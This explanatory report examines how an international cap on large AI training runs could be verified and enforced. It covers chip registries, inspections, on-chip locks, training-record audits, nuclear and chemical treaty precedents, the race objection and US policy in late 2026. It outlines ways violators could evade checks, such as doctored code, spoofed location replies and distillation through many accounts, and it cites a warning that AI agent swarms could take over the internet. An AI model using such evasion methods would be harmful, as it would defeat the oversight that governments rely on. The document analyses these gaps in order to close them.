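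### The scale of the task

In September, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2, in the United States, first, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. That could power about 675,000 H100 chips if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI also estimated in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year.

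Such growth means more chips to inspect, but also that most of the world's AI computing power is new. If growth held steady at 2.5-fold a year, the past year's chips would provide about 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). A registry that started today and ignored older chips would therefore cover about 60% of the total after one year and 84% after two.

A violator may need very little of this capacity. The table assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Real training is less efficient, so these runs would probably take two or three times as long.

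| Operations | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^26 | 100,000 | 3 months | 140 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 5,000 | 23 days | 7 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 12 days | 1.4 megawatts |
| 6 × 10^21 | 16 | 4 days | 22 kilowatts |

The first run needs as much power as a small city, while the third, the largest the draft superintelligence treaty would allow, needs no more than a large hospital. A stricter cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is harder to verify because smaller runs are easier to hide.

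### Methods of verification

#### Chip registries and supply-chain tracking

Under a chip registry, manufacturers record every AI chip they make, and owners report where they keep each chip and when they sell it. A chip that leaves the factory but never appears in a declared data centre may be a sign of a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could set up such a registry in under a year.

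Some proposals would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a violator may not need a large building. Chips come from a narrow supply chain. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones, and all of them depend on rare lithography machines.

No worldwide registry of chips exists. Smugglers and front companies can defeat a registry, and millions of chips were in use before anyone tried to track them centrally. American export controls already depend on knowing where chips go, and they have had problems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Senator Elizabeth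 Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. A registry that outsiders could audit would make it easier for them to settle such a dispute.

#### Satellite images and power use

Analysts can use satellite images to spot a large data centre under construction, along with its cooling equipment and electrical substation. They can also look for unexplained demand on the power grid. Governments and private researchers already do both.

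A violator can defeat these methods by spreading chips across several small sites or by putting them in a factory that already draws a lot of power. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and few house AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think a search for hidden sites might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

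#### On-site inspection

Each state lists its AI data centres, and foreign inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If an operator has secretly removed 1,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has removed only 50, the chance falls to 14%.

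Inspectors may miss sites that the state didn't declare, and a camera shows that a chip is present but not what it is computing. If nobody can verify that a declared cluster is doing permitted work, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require its owner to switch it off, and inspectors or other approved methods would have to confirm that it stays off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its visits.

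Verifying a ban by sending foreign inspectors into AI data centres needs no new technology, but a government would have to let its rivals into some of its most valuable buildings. No state admits foreign inspectors to its AI data centres for this purpose.

#### Mechanisms built into chips

Timing a chip's replies to a server could help inspectors locate the chip remotely. The server sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within four milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server. However, if someone extracts the key, they can use a cheap computer in the city where the chip is supposed to be to send the replies while the chip runs elsewhere.

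A more ambitious design adds a secure processor to the chip and seals both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or control which other chips it works with. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can move in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

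Some AI chips already have secret keys and other security features, but these are probably too weak to stop a determined state. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a tamper-proof device for checking location would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. New chip designs would take longer.

Each state would also suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. The draft treaty would allow officials to disable chips remotely, and a state with sole control of such a switch could cripple a rival's economy. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

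#### Checks of training records

Inspectors can also treat computing time as an accountant treats money. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs them for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours:

1. The operator declares every job and how many chip-hours it took.
2. Inspectors choose parts of some jobs at random and run them again on a small computer cluster that both sides trust.
3. If the results match, they accept those jobs and subtract their hours from the total.
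4. They calculate what the operator could have done with the remaining hours.

If the inspectors can account for 96% of the chip-hours, 288,000 remain unexplained. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that is enough for a run of just over 10^24 operations, so the operator could have broken the draft treaty's cap.

A violator might write code that behaves differently when inspectors rerun it. Even if the code is unaltered, a rerun may not match the original exactly, because AI chips can give slightly different results each time. The trusted clusters needed to rerun code don't exist yet, and neither do reliable tests for doctored code.

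#### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Employees may know about a secret project that no instrument would detect. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. With 20 people, the chance is 18%, and a government could make it much lower by choosing them for their loyalty.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear. Informants in a dictatorship would need a way to reach foreign inspectors and a safe place to go. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but they often can't show their evidence to third parties without exposing the source.

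#### Using several methods together

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They combine layers because three methods that each catch 60% of violations would together catch about 94% if their failures were unrelated. They believe states could eventually become confident in such a system, but it needs significant research first. They also warn that it could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

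Scher and Thiergart similarly find that most of the mechanisms they review would take years to develop. Until then, giving inspectors physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. States could therefore verify a treaty fairly soon if they accepted very intrusive inspections, or wait several years for methods that reveal less sensitive information.

### Violations that need few chips

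#### Copied weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Whoever receives it can use it on a few servers without doing the training run, the stage inspectors are most likely to notice.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in one data centre with very strong security and monitoring it closely. This would protect a secret model, but it can't recall an open-weight model or a copy stolen before the treaty.

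#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. The company that runs the stronger model may see only customers asking questions. Someone who wants 10 billion tokens of answers (a token is a word or part of one) could spread the requests over 10,000 accounts, so that each used a million tokens, about as many as a busy office might use.

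The training run would be small too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training an existing model with 100 billion parameters on those answers would take 6 × 10^21 operations, the smallest run in the table above. The draft treaty requires neither approval nor monitoring for a run of that size. Companies can look for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, so they are better placed to detect distillation than a foreign inspector who counts chips.

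#### Small post-training runs

A group with a capable model can also improve it in a particular field, such as hacking, with far less computation than the original training took. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover this post-training and the ordinary running of models. Inspectors would then have to tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones on many small clusters, most of which would be running only permitted jobs.

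### What made earlier treaties checkable

#### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can produce and instruments can detect. The agency assumes that a first bomb takes about eight kilograms of plutonium, so inspectors know how accurate their accounts must be.

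For many years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency looked mainly at what states declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on uranium enrichment, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same gap as the earlier inspections.

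#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, groups chemicals by how dangerous and how commercially useful they are. Plants that handle more than set quantities of these chemicals must declare it and may have to admit inspectors. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in 2023.

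Undeclared chemical weapons were harder to find. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again. The convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member has done so. An AI treaty could include the same right, but governments might be reluctant to use it.

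#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection regime. A few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and the equipment used to grow them can also make vaccines. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. States spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets.

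AI chips resemble uranium in some ways, because few factories make them and a large project needs many. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat the chips about as seriously as nuclear material. But chips give off no radiation and are hard to distinguish from other computer hardware at a distance. Model weights are more like bacteria, because one copy is enough to make more. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a useful precedent for verifying a cap on training, but a ban on possessing certain models would probably be about as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons.

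### The race objection

Opponents argue that a state that complies with a ban will lose to one that cheats. If companies in democracies stopped, they say, authoritarian governments would simply continue. The argument has four premises:

1. Whoever builds the most capable AI gains a large military and economic advantage.
2. A rival could break the agreement without anyone noticing in time.
3. A state that had complied could not catch up afterwards.
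4. The advantage of winning is worth more than the danger of racing.

The first premise is plausible, and many supporters of a ban accept it, since they fear what one government or company could do with an obedient superintelligence.

Mutual inspection can deter violations of a ban even if it would miss some of them. If a state would gain 100 units from cheating successfully and lose 300 if caught, cheating has a positive expected gain only when the chance of detection is below 25%. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make violations much harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long, so that a one-month run would take more than eight years.

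Rival states have inspected each other's weapons plants before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a gate can check for missiles because missiles are too large to leave any other way, but they would miss model weights stolen over a network. The second premise is therefore weak for large training runs and fairly strong for small ones.

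Whether a state that complied could catch up with one that cheated depends on what it gave up. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, developers could keep working until safety institutes found a model's risk unacceptable. A complying state would still have recent models, chips and experienced staff, and might be only months behind. A long ban that also restricted research would leave it further behind, because engineers would retire or change fields. So the third premise is a better argument against a long general ban than against a conditional treaty.

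The fourth premise matters most. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the state that builds it first loses as well, so both sides have a reason to stop. This shared interest depends on leaders believing in the danger. A president who thinks the risk of losing control is 1% may prefer to race, even if his rival thinks it is 30%. The shared interest also doesn't cover an obedient AI that one side could use against the other.

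Baker and colleagues accept part of the objection, observing that a side that complies alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. For instance, if a rival's poorly secured model would help terrorists make a weapon, the complying side's caution doesn't remove the danger. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but also a reason to want an agreement that stops both sides.

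Some Americans would rather maintain the US lead in AI than negotiate an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart concede that an agreement might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls preserved that lead and companies protected their model weights very well. The US government could then regulate its own developers without worrying about foreign ones. The Megaspeed case suggests that export controls alone may not be reliable enough to preserve the lead.

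### The political position in late 2026

#### The calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also wanted independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours that a slower pace was necessary.

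Amodei's essay came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* also reports President Trump's response that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. ABC News's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that others in the industry also opposed a coordinated slowdown.

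The four men are unusually well placed to know how fast AI is advancing, and slowing down would cost their companies money, so their warning deserves weight. But agreeing that everyone should slow down commits no one to anything until someone specifies by how much, and without that number, outsiders can't check whether companies are keeping their promise.

#### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work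 with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors and calls the accord's loophole "giant". Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors, but her question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

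Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for binding rules before the companies signed. In their September letter, which ARI (2026) published, the groups called for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

#### Bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

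Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models. Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

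Of these proposals, only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. It would still need a way to measure growth in capabilities, which is as hard as defining a threshold for superintelligence.

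Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, developers will by then need about a fifth as much as they do now. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to stop models, which would partly make up for the delay.

The debate has moved quickly. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. Anthropic has meanwhile circulated its own bill, which leaked about a month after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers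 it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and says it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

Only one Republican backs the SAFE AI Act, and Congress has not passed any of the three bills. None is an international agreement, so a developer in Shanghai could ignore them unless it wanted to do business in the United States.

#### Washington and Beijing

The US government prefers to work with its own companies, while China's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for keeping AI under human control. Neither the Chinese initiative nor the White House accord offers foreign inspectors access to domestic data centres.

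Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter rules on large-scale AI to avoid falling behind the other country. They cite American legislators who feared "ceding ground to China" and a Chinese discussion in which failing to develop was seen as the greatest threat to security. Verification could weaken this objection to a ban in both countries, but somebody would have to fund the research and test the methods before negotiators needed them.

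### What happens to a violator

Detecting a violation deters a government only if penalties follow. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes trade restrictions as the penalty. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators met common standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. A certified country that failed to apply these restrictions could lose its own certificate.

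The scheme gives most countries a strong reason to join, but it would be hard to tell whether a company had used uncertified AI to design a car or write an advertisement. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its armed forces.

| Instrument | Status | What a violator faces |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Damage to its reputation |
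| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The government may block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | No approval, so no lawful release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Civil penalties, emergency orders and liability for harm to third parties |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Researchers' proposal | Inspectors keep chips switched off if nobody can verify their use |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Researchers' proposal | The state must make the developer pause |
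| International AI Organization | Researchers' proposal | Loss of access to markets and chips |
| Nuclear safeguards | In force | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force | Loss of rights under the treaty, collective measures, referral to the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force | A complaint to the Security Council |

A fine can change a company's behaviour, but powerful states are much harder to punish. The IAEA can only refer a nuclear violation to the Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto. Under a similar system for AI, a small country that secretly trained a forbidden model could face sanctions within weeks, but the United States or China could veto sanctions against itself.

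If one of those two cheated, the other's most credible response would be to resume its own training. That threat deters cheating only if inspectors discover the violation early enough for the other side to catch up, so a treaty between the two would need much faster detection than one that could rely on courts or sanctions.
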